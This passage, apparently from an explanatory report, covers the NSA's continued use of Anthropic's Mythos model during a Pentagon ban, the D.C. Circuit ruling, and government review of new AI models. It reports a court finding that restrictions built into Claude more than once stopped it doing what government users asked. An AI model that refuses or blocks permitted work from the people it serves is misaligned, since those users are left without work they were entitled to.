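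That same month the Pentagon announced deals with several large technology companies for its classified networks, and all of them accepted "any lawful use". Pentagon officials considered the phrase essential to the military's flexibility, but White House officials did not think intelligence agencies needed it. The law already forbids the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad, so officials at both agencies were comfortable with a limit on surveillance of Americans.

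The clause would thus have done little to restrict the NSA. The Times mentioned no clause on autonomous weapons, the other use that Anthropic had refused, but that exception hardly matters to an agency that intercepts signals and protects networks. Anthropic could have supplied the NSA on these terms without giving up either of its positions.

The contract was more awkward for the Pentagon. The White House wanted it to be a model for other companies, and intelligence officials hoped it would lead to a similar agreement with OpenAI. If other companies got similar contracts, suppliers that had accepted an "any lawful use" clause might have asked why the NSA could manage without one.

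Some Pentagon officials did not want Anthropic back on any terms. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Times reporter in May that the department had been wrong to rely so heavily on one AI company. Asked whether Anthropic could do anything to return to favour, he replied, "not at the Department of War". The NSA is part of that department, so the White House was helping to arrange a contract between the NSA and Anthropic while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the company.

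It is not publicly known whether anyone signed the contract. The lack of public confirmation is little evidence either way, because the companies involved declined to discuss the subject, saying the work was classified. The June 12 order came about three weeks after the Times report and could easily have delayed the signing. The word "experimental" in August sounds more like a trial than a settled contract, but it may also have been a convenient label for an exception that the Pentagon did not want to publicize.

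Anthropic's bargaining position depended partly on the intelligence agencies' shortage of the Nvidia chips that other companies' newest models required. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy the hardware, but Congress still had to agree. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for suitable data centres. Once those are available, the NSA will find it easier to replace Mythos with a rival, and Anthropic will have less power to insist on its terms.

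### An exception to the Pentagon's ban

While the NSA kept using Mythos, the rest of the Pentagon continued to remove Anthropic's products. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered them removed within 180 days, or by the start of September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's software from weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing their Pentagon business.

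Within a month the Air Force told the same contractors to "stand by". They did not have to remove anything for now, but the instruction could change again depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official called this a temporary measure and insisted that the department-wide mandate was absolute. Officials told the Times that by then close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models. Maven, which analyses intelligence and suggests targets for air strikes, had also switched.

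The NSA escaped the ban because its leaders argued for Mythos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's August reprint, senior NSA officials said that losing the model would make it far harder to find and fix vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could get into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

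These people had an interest in keeping a tool they liked, and their argument was about losing all access to Mythos permanently. It explains why an administration that was punishing Anthropic elsewhere made an exception for the company at the NSA. It doesn't show that a few weeks without Mythos 5 did much damage, particularly if some teams still had the older preview.

### What the court rulings mean for the agency

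The D.C. Circuit's September ruling left this arrangement possible. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He rejected the company's free speech claim because the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. He also held that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

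The purchasing law at issue allows an agency to exclude a supplier once it has made the necessary findings. Katsas upheld the Pentagon's decision to do so, but did not order the department to apply it everywhere. Hegseth can therefore keep allowing an exception for the NSA or end it. Judge Lin's August ruling against the other designation would not prevent him from ending it, because the surviving designation is enough to exclude Claude.

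Anthropic's request for a rehearing could change that. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only remove the ban, and would not oblige the NSA or any other part of the Pentagon to buy from it.

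### The NSA as a tester of new models

In August the administration told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that the government would review their new models. Officials wanted to ensure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, which users can modify. One executive whose company had heard the plan objected that these can be just as dangerous, and many come from China.

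The NSA has a central part in this work. On August 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. DiMolfetta described the testing programme as voluntary, whereas the Times wrote that officials had told the companies their models would be reviewed. The difference may be small in practice, since every developer had seen in June what Commerce could do to a model that worried the government.

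This gives the NSA a second reason to work with Anthropic, one that does not depend on the unsigned or unannounced contract. But the agency could have early access to test each new Claude model before its release and still lack permission to use it every day to search networks for flaws.

Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9 and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for it, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. There is no public report that the NSA has it. According to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026), the agency issued a warning about encryption in the first week of December, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 that it was prompted by weaknesses their still newer, unreleased models had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither the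 warning nor the disclosure establishes whether the NSA used those models itself or only received the results.
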